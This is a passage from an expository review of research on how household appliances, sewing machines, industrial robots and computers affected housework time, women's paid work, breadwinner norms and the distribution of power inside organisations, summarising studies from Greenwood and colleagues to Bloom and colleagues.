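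Of the 38 minutes a day that the stove appeared to save, 23 came from cleaning and only seven from cooking. The effect on cleaning could be real, since a writer in the *Ladies' Home Journal* estimated in 1908 that giving up the coal stove would halve the work of cleaning the kitchen. But 94.5 per cent of Egyptian households already had a stove, and the few without one may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, a possibility Assaad and Ragab could not rule out. Even if the whole saving is real, it is about a sixth of the difference between married women, who did 287 minutes of chores a day, and married men, who did 49.

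Better evidence comes from programmes that gave some people access and not others. Center for Global Development's *What We Know About Decreasing Domestic Drudgery in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reviews 25 experiments and similar studies from the past fifteen years:

| What households received | Studies that found time savings |
|---|---|
| Bottled gas instead of wood or charcoal | 6 of 6 |
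| Improved cookstoves | 4 of 6 |
| Electricity, or a more reliable supply | 6 of 7 |
| Water closer to home | 5 of 5 |

The review found no rigorous studies of washing machines or dishwashers in these countries. A 2021 study by Tewari and Wang, cited by Assaad and Ragab, comes close. It found that a Chinese rebate for buying appliances led to more appliances and less housework, mainly for women. A rebate is useful to researchers because it gives families a reason to buy that is unrelated to how much washing they have.

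These results are easier to reconcile with the Australian ones if the rebound differs by task. A family with bottled gas has no reason to fetch firewood, but people want cleaner clothes and floors when cleaning becomes easier. If so, the first fuel and water connections would save the most time, and appliances added later would save less. This is an inference from studies in very different countries, and nobody has followed the same families through both stages.

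In poor countries, gas and water can reduce a woman's housework by hours a week, but her husband may not take on a share of what remains. The review reports that women in low- and middle-income countries do nearly 30 hours of domestic work a week and men just under ten. Only 4 per cent of the studies measured whether women gained more say in their own lives.

### The gap since 2003

In the United States, the housework gap between husbands and wives has recently narrowed without any comparable change in household appliances. Science News' *Married men are doing more cleaning and laundry than in the past* reports an analysis by Melissa Milkie and colleagues of the American Time Use Survey, a national diary survey. Over the twenty years from 2003, married women's housework fell from 18.5 to 17.7 hours a week and married men's rose from 10.1 to 11.2, so the gap fell from 8.4 hours to 6.5.

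The change was larger in cooking, cleaning and laundry. In 2003–2005, wives spent 4.2 hours on these chores for every hour their husbands spent, and in 2022–2023 they spent 2.5. The Maryland Population Research Center (2025) says the fall in women's hours came mainly from changes in the population, such as a growing number of younger wives with college degrees, who do less housework. These population changes do not account for the rise in men's hours, which the researchers attribute to changes in behaviour or in ideas about who should do housework.

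The pandemic seems to have narrowed the gap between men's and women's housework. Both sexes did more at home in 2020. Women's hours had largely returned to their earlier level by 2023, but men kept up some of the extra work. Binder's *Gender Convergence in Couples' Time Use Following the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that changes in husbands' hours account for all of the recent convergence in housework, whereas changes in wives' hours drove earlier convergence. According to the American Institute for Boys and Men, the weekly gap in housework and childcare among couples with a child under six fell from 18.6 hours to 14.8.

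Women aged 15 and over still spent more time than men on household activities in 2025, averaging 2.38 hours a day to men's 1.58, according to WIA Report's *Federal Report Reveals Significant Gender Differences in How Americans Spend Their Day*. Men also had more time for leisure and sport, with 5.8 hours a day to women's 5.0, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026).

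By the definition used here, the division of housework hours was transformed over the century. Women did about twelve times as much housework as men in 1900 and less than twice as much in 2005. But the timing does not suggest that appliances were the cause. Housewives' hours hardly changed while electricity, irons and washing machines spread. The gap narrowed later because women took jobs, men did more housework, and hours dropped around 1970 for reasons nobody has fully explained.

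Smart-home appliances, which run on schedules or spoken commands, extend the older kind of automation. A robot vacuum cleaner does the pushing, but someone has to clear the floor first and empty the dust, much as someone had to stand beside the washing machine of the 1920s. AI assistants can also do some of the planning, such as turning a list of what is in the fridge into a week's menus and a grocery order. This could save hours, since shopping, management and travel were the part of housework that grew most between the 1920s and 1965. But a husband's share of the planning grows only if he uses the assistant too. If only his wife uses it, she still has to remember the allergies, notice that the children have outgrown their shoes and check the order.

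## Household appliances and women's paid work, 1850s to today

About 5 per cent of married women in the United States worked for pay in 1900, compared with about half in 1980. If appliances helped them take those jobs, the machines changed the housewife's role far more than her hours of housework suggest. The slow fall in housewives' hours that Cowan and Ramey found does not rule this out, because a woman at home all day may use a washing machine to wash more often, while a woman with a job can use it to finish the washing in an evening.

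The best-known version of this argument is in *Engines of Liberation*, by the economists Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005). They cite a 1945–46 trial in which the Rural Electrification Authority timed farm wives doing laundry. One, Mrs Verett, took about eight and a half hours to wash and iron a 38-pound load without electricity, and less than two and a half with an electric washer, dryer and iron and a new water heater. Her old equipment included a gas-powered washing machine, so a woman with only a scrubboard might have saved more.

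### A model of the decision to take a job

Greenwood and colleagues built a mathematical model of married couples. Each spouse has 112 waking hours a week. The husband always has a 40-hour job and does no housework. The wife does all the housework and chooses between a 40-hour job and none. The couple care about what they can buy, about home goods such as meals and clean clothes, and about leisure:

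Satisfaction = 0.33 × ln(purchases) + 0.20 × ln(home goods) + 0.47 × ln(leisure)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of leisure, for example, adds the same amount of satisfaction. Housework takes 58 hours a week without appliances and 18 hours with them. Appliances also produce more home goods, but the couple enjoy these whether or not the wife has a job, so the extra goods do not affect her choice to work.

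The core of the model fits into a single week if savings and the cost of the appliances are left out. Let p be a woman's pay as a fraction of a man's, and let L be the couple's leisure if the wife stays at home. Her job multiplies their income by 1 + p and takes 40 hours from their leisure, so she takes it if

0.33 × ln(1 + p) > 0.47 × ln(L / (L − 40))

Without appliances, L is 224 − 40 − 58 = 126 hours. With them it is 166. Women earned 48 per cent as much as men in 1900 and 59 per cent as much in 1980, which gives four cases:

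| Couple's situation | Gain from her pay | Loss from less leisure | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appliances, 1900 pay | 0.129 | 0.180 | Stays at home |
| No appliances, 1980 pay | 0.153 | 0.180 | Stays at home |
| Appliances, 1900 pay | 0.129 | 0.130 | Almost indifferent |
| Appliances, 1980 pay | 0.153 | 0.130 | Takes the job |

Better pay alone does not lead her to take a job, because working on top of 58 hours of housework would leave her too little leisure. Appliances alone make her indifferent between taking a job and staying home. With both, she takes a job.

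In the full model, couples also save, retire, and differ in how much they can earn. The price of appliances falls by 8.3 per cent a year, and couples decide when to buy, with richer ones generally buying first. The share of wives with jobs rises from zero in 1900 to 54 per cent in 1980 and later settles at 51. When Greenwood and colleagues narrow only the pay gap, the share reaches 10 per cent. When they make only appliances cheaper, it settles at 28 per cent. Cheaper appliances alone therefore account for 55 per cent of the rise, and the remaining 13 of the 51 points appear only when both changes happen together. Higher wages for men and women alike do not change the share in this model, because the couple's greater wealth cancels the greater reward for working.

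These figures come from a calibrated simulation, not from a comparison of women who bought appliances with women who did not. Greenwood and colleagues chose the weights of 0.33 and 0.20 so that the model would match the United States in 1980, when half of married women worked, so that match is not evidence for the model. They also took from Lebergott a fall in housework from 58 hours to 18, and assumed that appliances caused all of it. If housework had fallen only to the 43.5 hours that Ramey estimates for housewives in 1975, the loss from less leisure in the table's last row would be 0.157 instead of 0.130. That loss would exceed the gain, so the wife would stay at home. Other weights could make the model match 1980 again, but appliances would then probably account for less of the rise in married women's paid work.

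Greenwood and colleagues also tried a version in which women could work any number of hours, and appliances explained about half of the rise. That result depends on appliances substituting easily for housework. If they complemented it, cheaper appliances would lead women to do more housework and less paid work, which is roughly what Cowan described. Two earlier estimates favour substitution, but both are based on business-cycle fluctuations, not the long-run changes the model is meant to explain.

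### Testing the model

Women with jobs can afford more appliances, so economists testing the model have looked for changes in price or ownership that did not depend on a woman's own decision.

Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008), in *Assessing the "Engines of Liberation"*, compared countries and found that women's participation in the labour force (the share who have a job or are looking for one) rose more where appliances became cheaper relative to other consumer prices. The result held when they allowed for government spending, economic growth and lasting differences between countries. Because women's demand for appliances could itself affect the price, they also used only the part of the price change predicted by manufacturing prices and the terms of trade. In the United Kingdom, cheaper appliances accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the rise in women's participation between 1975 and 1999.

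*The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation* (Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer, 2010) uses data from the US censuses of 1960 and 1970. According to the University of Notre Dame, the share of married women who worked rose from 33 to 43 per cent over the decade, and the share of households with washers, dryers and freezers rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Coen-Pirani and colleagues predicted whether a married woman owned an appliance from the ownership rate among single women in her state, because single women's purchases should reflect local prices and shops but not whether married women have jobs. A 2008 draft attributes about a third of the rise in married women's participation to appliances, and another version attributes about 40 per cent.

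Single women's participation did not rise in the 1960s, so a general boom in jobs for women is an unlikely explanation. But employers may also have become more willing to hire wives in the states where families were growing richer, and the method cannot separate these possibilities. Lugauer doubts that appliances reduced women's housework hours, because he expects a rebound. If he is right, the time for paid work must have come out of women's leisure or sleep.

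Peru is a sharper test because a large fall in appliance prices came from abroad. The country opened its economy to trade in the early 1990s and made few appliances itself. In *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025) found that between 1994 and 2017 the import prices of refrigerators and washing machines fell by 74 and 71 per cent relative to the average worker's income. Imports of each grew tenfold. Over roughly the same years, the share of women aged 25 to 50 in the labour force rose from 36 to 58 per cent, while men's stayed at about 90 per cent.

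A washing machine is of little use without electricity and running water, and in 1993 only 36 per cent of Peruvian households had both. Medina and colleagues compared districts by how many homes had these services at the start. By 2017, appliance ownership had risen by about 29 percentage points more in fully connected districts than in unconnected ones, and women's labour force participation by about 17 points more. The extra rise in participation was about 20 points for married women and 7 for single women. It was larger for younger women, who had more years to use a machine. Among women aged 50 to 65 in couples where the husband worked, cheaper appliances made no clear difference to participation.

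Men's participation also rose by about 8 points more in the connected districts. Appliances are unlikely to explain this, since men did little housework. These districts probably had other advantages that drew people into work. Medina and colleagues allowed for trade, education and trends in the districts before 1993, but they needed the 1981 census to measure those trends, and it left out about a third of the districts.

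To estimate the national effect, they then built their own model. In it, a 75 per cent fall in appliance prices raised women's participation in paid work by 4 percentage points among couples with electricity or running water, who made up about half the population. That is about a tenth of the national rise. The extra women looking for work also lowered women's pay by about 3 percentage points relative to men's, so in the model appliances narrowed the gender gap in employment but widened it in pay.

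| Study | Place and period | Share of the rise in women's paid work due to appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | United States, 1900–1980 | 55% (simulation) |
| Coen-Pirani and colleagues | United States, 1960–1970 | 33% or 40%, depending on the version |
| Cavalcanti and Tavares | United Kingdom, 1975–1999 | 10–15% |
| Medina and colleagues | Peru, 1993–2017 | About 10% |

Some of the variation is expected, because the first machines in a home save more time than later ones. But the largest estimate also depends the most on assumptions.

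*Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women's labor supply* (Munro, 2025) casts doubt on the method behind some of these results. Munro used Brazilian data from 1991 to 2010 and found a link between washing machines and married women's work about as strong as the one in the American data for 1960 and 1970. She got the same result when she replaced washing machines with televisions. Since televisions save no housework, the link may reflect something that comes with owning either machine, such as a rising income or a move to a town with more jobs. When Munro used a method better suited to identifying cause and effect, based on how many women worked in household services, washing machines appeared to reduce women's labor force participation. She concluded that there was too little evidence to say that appliances increase it.

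Television may draw women into work in another way, for instance by showing them wives with careers. But a test that cannot distinguish the effect of a washing machine from that of a television cannot show that saved time is the cause. The Peruvian comparison may have the same weakness, because televisions need electricity too. However, married women, who do more of the housework, responded about three times as strongly as single women, which fits the saved-time explanation.

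In India, stoves, refrigerators and washing machines have become widespread, but women's participation in the labour force has declined despite strong economic growth since the 1980s, according to Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation*. The article examines whether women's jobs lead families to buy appliances, which would reverse the usual explanation that appliances help women take jobs.

Appliances probably helped some married women take paid work, and the effect was probably larger in the 1960s than in recent decades. The evidence does not support the claim that appliances caused most of the rise in married women's employment.

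### The sewing machine at home and in the factory

The sewing machine came before electric appliances, and women could use it to earn money as well as to save time. They could make their family's clothes, sew for customers at home, or sew in a factory. Singer introduced its first home machine in 1856. It cost about $125 when an average family earned about $500 a year, so Singer let buyers pay five dollars down and the rest in monthly instalments. Sewing was also one of the few paid jobs that people considered respectable for women. The reformer Caroline Dall wrote in 1859 that society's command to uneducated women was "Marry, stitch, die, or do worse".

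Arenas-Arroyo (2025), in *'The Queen of Inventions'*, searched old newspapers for the year in which a Singer agent first appeared in each American county, and compared the counties through the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880. Before the agents came, counties that would get one early showed no sign of diverging from the others. Ten years after an agent's arrival, the share of women working as dressmakers or seamstresses had risen by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 1.1 per cent:

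| Women | Share working as dressmakers | Rise after ten years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Married | 0.8% | 0.3 |
| Single heads of household | 3.6% | 0.6 |

The true effect may have been larger, because census takers often recorded a married woman who sewed for money as "keeping house". After Singer arrived, the number of dressmakers rose in the Boston and New York city directories but fell in the census. Newspaper advertisements for dressmakers also became more common. Children in these counties worked less and went to school more, especially the children of single mothers.

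The gains went to white women, and Arenas-Arroyo found no clear effect on Black women's employment. The new work was in garment making, which was already women's work, and she points out that the machine may have reinforced women's concentration there even as it brought them an income.

*Liberation Technology?* (Ager and Coluccia 2026) uses Massachusetts's better records to separate the sewing machine's effects in factories from its effects at home. It measures a town's exposure to factory sewing by the share of workers who in 1860 were in industries that later adopted the machine. For home sewing, it uses the year the town's first sewing machine shop opened. The paper compares 302 towns and then follows about 100,000 women from one census to the next, which matters because women may have moved to towns with new factories.

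In the factory towns, girls from poorer families who were aged 5 to 15 in 1860 were more likely to have a job by 1870. They were also less likely to marry and had fewer children, and these differences lasted until 1900. Outcomes for girls from richer families hardly changed, since few of them would have worked in a factory anyway.

Where a shop opened, poorer girls grew up to work more, while richer girls grew up to work less, marry more and have more children. Women's clubs also grew in number and size in towns with shops, especially the more prosperous ones. This last finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that some wealthier women spent the time they saved on civic life.

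Ager and Coluccia attribute the difference to the stigma against paid work for middle- and upper-class women, and to the few white-collar jobs open to them. Poor families needed the money and faced less disapproval for earning it. The same machine therefore moved poorer women toward employment and reinforced richer women's roles as wives and mothers. Averaging over the whole town would have hidden this difference and shown only that women's employment rose.

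This result complicates the model in *Engines of Liberation*, in which a wife weighs her pay against her leisure and nobody disapproves of her choice. Greenwood and colleagues accept that changing norms may have mattered, but they argue that new attitudes could not have brought women into work while housework still took up so much of their week. The Massachusetts evidence suggests that where people disapproved of wives who worked, saving women time did not bring them into the workforce either.

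### Breadwinner norms and industrial robots

Industrial robots save no time at home, so researchers can use them to study norms separately from housework. Robots mostly do jobs that men used to do, such as welding and moving heavy parts, so they lower men's pay relative to women's. Standard economic theory predicts that wives will then do more paid work, because their time is worth relatively more and because the family has lost income.

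Costanzo (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Intra-Household Labor Supply*, found the opposite in the United States. He used the American Time Use Survey and studied couples with a child aged ten or under. He estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1990 and the number of robots that each industry later installed. Local conditions, such as strong unions, might affect both robots and working hours, so he predicted American robot use from robot use in the same industries in five European countries. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers changed the couples' average day as follows:

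| Minutes a day | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −15 | +14 |
| Childcare | +6 | No clear change |
| Leisure | +7 | No clear change |

The pay gap narrowed in the exposed areas, mainly because men's wages fell. Costanzo attributes the couples' response to the breadwinner norm, the expectation that a husband should earn more than his wife. As a man's pay falls towards his wife's, the couple restore the difference by having him work more and her work less.

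To test this explanation, he compared areas by the share of people who in 1990 belonged to religious denominations with traditional views of the family, such as the Southern Baptists. For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, women in two-earner couples cut their paid work by about 40 minutes a day in the more traditional areas and about 14 minutes in the less traditional ones, although the difference is only weakly significant. Men's response was about the same in both kinds of area. Robots had no clear effect on the paid work of people without a partner, as one would expect if the cause lies within couples.

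Costanzo then estimated how much the norm costs. In his model, a couple value each dollar that the wife earns at exp(−7.27 × s^4.19) dollars, where s is her hourly wage as a share of the couple's combined hourly wages. The cost is small while she earns much less than her husband and rises steeply as she catches up:

| Wife's share of combined wages | Value to the couple of each dollar she earns |
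|---|---|
| 30% | 95 cents |
| 40% | 86 cents |
| 50% | 67 cents |
| 60% | 43 cents |

With this norm in the model, the gap in paid hours between husbands and wives is about twice as large as without it. But the norm explains much less of the effect of robots. Costanzo simulated a 4 per cent fall in pay for the lowest-paid third of men, roughly what three more robots per 1,000 workers would cause, and the gap in paid work widened by only 1.7 per cent. His measured effects imply that the same three robots would widen it by 88 minutes a day, about two-thirds of the average gap of 130 minutes in his sample. The simulation leaves out any rise in women's pay. Including one would make the norm matter more, but is unlikely to account for such a large difference. Either something besides the norm keeps women at home or the measured effects are too large. When Costanzo also allowed for competition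 from Chinese imports, the shift towards childcare disappeared, and the fall in women's paid work became less certain.

The evidence for the influence of norms is therefore stronger on which women respond to a new technology than on how much they respond. In both nineteenth-century Massachusetts and the recent American data, women's response depended on what people around them thought a wife should do. A technology that saves a woman time or raises her relative pay can change her role only if her family and neighbours will accept the change. If the penalty for breaking the norm rises as steeply as Costanzo estimates, a technology could narrow the pay gap between husbands and wives quite easily at first, then meet growing resistance as wives' pay approached their husbands'.

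A technology can also change norms. Greenwood and colleagues mention research suggesting that attitudes changed gradually as more women went out to work. If so, a machine that at first brings only a few wives into paid work could make it easier for others to follow, and a study of its first ten or twenty years would miss most of its effect.

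## Computers and power inside organisations, 1958 to the 2010s

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published a forecast of management in the 1980s in the *Harvard Business Review*. They expected computers to reduce the number of middle managers and move control back to the top of the organisation. Middle managers collect information from the people below them, condense it and pass it up. If a computer did that work, senior managers would see the figures unfiltered and could run the organisation with fewer people in between.

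Other writers, including the sociologists Daniel Bell and Jacques Ellul, expected technical experts to gain power. They reasoned that computers were hard to understand, so the people who understood them would decide how to use them, and managers and politicians would come to depend on their advice. By the time *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and Sertel, 1970) surveyed the literature, scholars had argued for almost every possible outcome. Most forecasters assumed that computers would favour the same kind of person everywhere.

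### Forty-two American cities

A research group at the University of California, Irvine, tested that assumption in American local government. Cities were suitable for the study because nearly all the larger ones used computers by the mid-1970s, but their forms of government differed. In a council-manager city, an elected council hires a professional manager to run the administration, while in a strong-mayor city the elected mayor runs it. The council-manager form came from a movement, begun around 1900, to take politics out of city administration. Many later reformers hoped computers would continue that work.

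The group began with a postal survey of 403 cities and 310 counties in 1975, which Dutton and Kraemer (1977) analysed in *Technology and Urban Management*. Where computers sent top managers simple, frequent reports, such as comparisons of planned and actual results, chief executives tended to say that computers had strengthened their control. Such reports were most common where top managers controlled decisions about computing. But the executives were judging their own gains, and the group did not ask the staff below them whether they had lost anything.

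The main study in *The interests served by technological reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979) used data collected in 1976 from 42 cities with more than 50,000 people. All 42 already used computers, and the researchers chose them to vary in how advanced their computing was. Six investigators visited the cities, spending an average of three person-weeks in each. They interviewed officials, read records and collected questionnaires from managers, mayors, council members and planners. They judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official. Two investigators normally covered each city and settled disagreements by going back to the case history.

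Kraemer and Dutton compared five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Who should gain influence |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Professional managers |
| Technocratic politics | Technical experts, here the planners who worked with statistics and computer models |
| Old-style politics | Elected mayors and councils |
| Pluralistic politics | Managers, planners and elected officials together |
| Reinforcement politics | Whoever already controls the city government |

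Computing had changed the influence of at least one kind of official in about 80 per cent of the cities. This result counts against the argument, made by some scholars, that computers had no political effect because officials ignored the printouts. The changes were usually slight, partly because officials made limited use of the machines. The cities kept data banks on matters such as population and the local economy, but any given kind of official generally used them in only about 10 per cent of cities. Officials made more use of the systems that tracked spending, staff and workloads, and managers in about half of the cities regularly used these to monitor departments.

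| Official | Cities where computing raised the official's influence |
|---|---|
| Planners | 27% |
| Managers | 27% |
| Mayors | 19% |
| Department heads | 18% |
| Councils | 5% |

The sample is so small that 27 per cent is about eleven cities. Neither managers nor planners gained influence often enough to support the hypothesis that favoured them. Elected officials did worse. Councils lost influence in 20 per cent of cities, four times as often as they gained it.

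Kraemer and Dutton found that one official's gains were largely unrelated to another's. If officials had been sharing the benefits, as the pluralistic hypothesis held, they should have gained in the same cities. The hypothesis had at first seemed to fit best because several kinds of official had gained, and where one kind used computers heavily the others usually did too. But an average over many cities can make separate winners look like sharing. If the mayor gains in five of ten cities and the manager gains in the other five, each gains in half the cities but they never gain together.

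They then looked at who ran each city. Computing tended to raise the mayor's influence in strong-mayor cities and the manager's in council-manager cities. In larger cities it tended to move influence away from the top manager and toward the planners and the operating departments, which already had more independence there than in small cities. Managers were also less likely to gain where mayors and councils had a strong say in decisions about computing. The reinforcement hypothesis predicts this pattern, while the first four hypotheses can't explain it because each predicts the same winners in every city.

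The councils' losses are harder to explain, because a council can dismiss its manager and so formally outranks the manager. Kraemer and Dutton argue that the reform movement had already given appointed officials more power in practice, and that computing reinforced this actual control rather than formal rank. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but harder to test, since a researcher can describe almost any winner as someone who already held power. The comparison of mayors with managers is less open to this problem, because a city's form of government does not depend on who gained from its computers.

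Kraemer and Dutton acknowledged that they had studied only cities with at least a moderate level of automation, had observed at one time a change that happens over years, and had relied on a single definition of a power shift. They also acknowledged that, because they looked only inside the government, they could say little about whether computers strengthened it against the public. Another weakness is that the investigators knew who ran each city when they rated the gains, which may have influenced their ratings.

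Studies elsewhere reached similar conclusions. In Alan Westin's cases from federal, state and local agencies, computers consolidated power, and there was no sign that information specialists were displacing managers. Erik Hoffman studied the Soviet Union, where rule by experts seemed plausible, and concluded that the Communist Party's leaders would use computers to pursue their traditional goals. *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer of the Irvine group, made the argument at book length and was part of the evidence behind Winner's scepticism about the personal computer. Writing about the internet, Philip Agre later objected that a technology can strengthen several competing forces at once.

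### Machine tools and hospital scanners

City officials mostly decided how to use computers that other people had designed. In David Noble's history of automatic machine tools, managers influenced the design itself by backing numerical control, in which technicians instead of machinists wrote the machine's instructions. But running the tools still required skilled machinists, whose knowledge gave them bargaining power, so choosing the design did not settle who would be in control.

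The sociologist Stephen Barley examined this kind of knowledge in a 1986 study of CT scanners, which use X-rays and a computer to produce cross-sections of the body. Radiologists, who are doctors, interpret the images, and technologists run the machines. Barley observed two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, before the scanners arrived and for almost nine months after they began to operate. Black, Carlile and Repenning summarise his observations in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (2004).

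Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT scanning, and transferred two technologists who did not. For three weeks the radiologist gave the technologists more and more discretion, and they began to solve problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began to take turns in the scanning area. The technologists, who now knew more about the scanner than the new radiologists did, taught them discreetly and were sometimes asked what a scan showed, which reversed the usual roles. The new radiologists became anxious about making mistakes and blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. Eventually they withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine scanning decisions by themselves.

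Urban recruited an experienced radiologist from outside and paired him with one of its own who had kept up with the research. Its eight technologists had worked with X-rays and other imaging but not with CT. The doctors gave orders without reasons, sometimes contradicted themselves, and took over the controls. The technologists could not see a method to learn, so they kept asking what to do, and the doctors concluded that the technologists were not trying. After four weeks the doctors stayed away to make the technologists more independent, but the technologists kept interrupting them in their office. The doctors came back two weeks later.

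Urban's technologists gained some independence only after the hospital moved out the four that doctors considered least competent, and inexperienced radiologists began to rotate through. Unlike their counterparts at Suburban, these radiologists often asked for help. They also stayed in the room. Doctors at Urban kept more of their traditional authority than those at Suburban.

Black and colleagues built a simulation from Barley's account to explain how the difference grew. People who operate a machine learn how it works, and people who know how it works are more likely to operate it, so a lead in knowledge tends to grow. At Urban, doctors started ahead and left the technologists little chance to learn. At Suburban, the technologists knew more than the doctors who arrived in the fourth week, and the doctors' retreat widened the technologists' lead. In the simulation, a hospital gets the benefits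 of the scanner fastest when the two groups have similar expertise in running it. The hospitals had bought the same technology, but their managers strongly influenced the starting point through their choice of staff.

Even at Suburban, the doctors' rank changed only a little. The technologists gained control over how to make the scans, but the radiologists still made the diagnoses and kept the higher standing that came with that work.

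Barley's evidence that the two departments changed differently is also open to dispute. He had plotted how the percentage of operating decisions made by doctors changed over time and fitted straight lines to the figures. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome*, reanalysed the data with a curve, a transformation that suits percentages better, and fewer variables to mark the phases. With these changes, the two departments did not decentralise at different rates or go through different numbers of phases. Doctors at Urban may still have made more of the decisions throughout, and Barley's observations of how people behaved do not depend on the regressions. But the two hospitals may have decentralised at a similar pace, and even if they differed, two cases would be weak evidence for a general rule.

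Barley came to think researchers had taken the lesson too far. Leonardi and Barley (2010), in *What's Under Construction Here*, argue that scholars who wanted to refute determinism paid too little attention to power and to the physical features of technology. Even if identical machines can lead to different outcomes, different machines may still push organisations in different directions.

### Finding out and asking

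*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) separates technologies that make it easier for people to find things out for themselves from those that make it easier to ask someone else. Researchers usually lump the two together. The paper's example of the first is a nurse, who can now diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor. Its example of the second is an ambassador to a distant country, who could once make decisions as important as whether to go to war because instructions from home took too long to arrive. Now the ministry can give instructions by telephone, and the ambassador decides much less.

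Their model starts from a worker who meets many kinds of problem, some common and some rare. The worker learns to handle the common ones and passes the rest to a manager. Teaching the worker more kinds of problem costs money, but it saves the manager's time. To put numbers on this, suppose that a worker who learns a share z of the kinds of problem, starting with the most common, still has to pass up (1 − z)² of all the problems. A worker who learns 60 per cent of the kinds then passes up only 16 per cent of the problems. Let a be the yearly cost of teaching a worker every kind of problem, and c the cost of the manager's time if the worker passed up everything. The cost per worker is

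Cost = a × z + c × (1 − z)²

and it is lowest when 1 − z = a / 2c. Suppose that a is $30,000, and that answering all of one worker's problems would take a quarter of the time of a manager who costs $150,000, so that c is $37,500. The cheapest arrangement changes as follows:

| Case | Kinds of problem the worker learns | Problems passed to the manager | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 16% | 25 |
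| Learning becomes half as expensive | 80% | 4% | 100 |
| Asking becomes half as expensive | 20% | 64% | 12.5 |

Workers make more decisions themselves when learning becomes easier, and refer more of them to the manager when asking becomes easier. In the last example, the manager can oversee fewer workers because each worker asks four times as many questions, and each question takes half as long. With other assumptions the number of workers could rise, so the general model doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. The same reasoning applies one level higher, with a plant manager in place of the worker and a head office in place of the manager.

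To test the model, Bloom and colleagues interviewed plant managers at manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries in 2006. They matched the answers to records of each firm's software that a market research company had collected to sell to computer suppliers. The largest sample has about 950 firms. They measured a plant manager's autonomy by how much the manager could invest without head office's approval, and by who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They measured workers' autonomy by who set the pace of work and who allocated tasks.

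They treated two kinds of software as ways of finding things out. Enterprise resource planning, or ERP, puts a firm's orders, stocks, production and finances into one system, so that a plant manager can look up which orders a shortage will delay. Computer-aided design and manufacturing, or CAD/CAM, helps people on the factory floor solve production problems. An intranet, a private network connecting a firm's sites, stood for cheaper asking. The estimates allow for differences in country, industry, size, education and the number of computers per employee:

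| Technology | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager's autonomy | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Intranet | Plant manager's autonomy | −0.19 standard deviations |
| CAD/CAM | Chance that workers mostly decide both pace and tasks | +10 percentage points |
| Intranet | Chance that workers mostly decide both pace and tasks | −4 percentage points (could be chance) |
| CAD/CAM | Number of people reporting directly to the plant manager | About 28% more |

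The opposite signs in the first two rows are hard to explain with other theories. Both technologies should have increased plant managers' autonomy if computers mainly made plants easier to coordinate, or reduced it if computers mainly helped head office see what was going on.

The differences in plant managers' autonomy are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if use of ERP rose by 20 percentage points, average autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. They consider this substantial because it equals the effect of a 38 per cent increase in the share of employees with degrees, but it would be hard to notice in any one plant.

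The result for workers contrasts with Noble's account of numerical control, from which computer-aided manufacturing developed, but it rests on little evidence. On average only 3 per cent of the firms had CAD/CAM, or about 18 of the 614 sampled. Workers mostly controlled both their pace and their tasks in only 8 per cent of firms.

The reinforcement hypothesis could explain the whole pattern differently. A head office that wants control may install an intranet, while a firm that already trusts its plant managers may buy software to inform them. In both cases, the technology would reflect how the firm already distributes power, without having changed it.

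To test whether the technologies themselves affected plant managers' autonomy, Bloom and colleagues looked for reasons to adopt them that had nothing to do with how a firm was organised. For enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading seller, started. Among 161 firms in continental Europe, those nearer Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had more autonomy. For intranets, they used the price of leased telephone lines, which differs between countries and affects the cost of running an intranet. Plant managers had more autonomy where lines were expensive, especially in industries that relied heavily on intranets.

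Both tests find effects in the direction the model predicts, but the effects are so large that they are hard to believe. The estimate for ERP is 1.9 standard deviations, ten times the simple estimate, and the one for intranets is about 15 times the simple estimate. Bloom and colleagues accept that distance and telephone prices predict adoption less strongly than they would like. The evidence that technology changed where decisions were made, and did not only follow such changes, is therefore only suggestive.

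### Who sets up the system, and where the information goes

By the 1980s many people thought that Leavitt and Whisler's forecast had come true. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993) cites an estimate that computers had eliminated about two million American middle-management jobs, almost a third of the total. But according to *Middle Management Downsizing*, earlier research had indicated that computers increased the number of middle managers, and the findings of thirty years of studies were inconsistent.

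A study by Alain Pinsonneault and Kenneth Kraemer, described in Kraemer and Dedrick's *Computing and Public Organizations* (1997), offers a way to reconcile them. The effect of computers on middle managers depended on who controlled the organisation and who controlled its computers. Where top managers controlled both, they tended to use computers to replace middle managers. Where control of both was spread out, middle managers used computers to make themselves more valuable and kept or increased their numbers. Large cuts usually also required an outside shock, such as a heavy loss of revenue or markets. Leavitt and Whisler's forecast was therefore roughly right for centralised organisations in trouble.

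For years, people inside organisations argued over whether a central unit or each department should run the computers, usually citing efficiency and service. But when James Danziger and colleagues surveyed 1,846 computer users in 46 American cities, the users rated the quality of the two arrangements almost identically. The researchers concluded that the argument was really about power.

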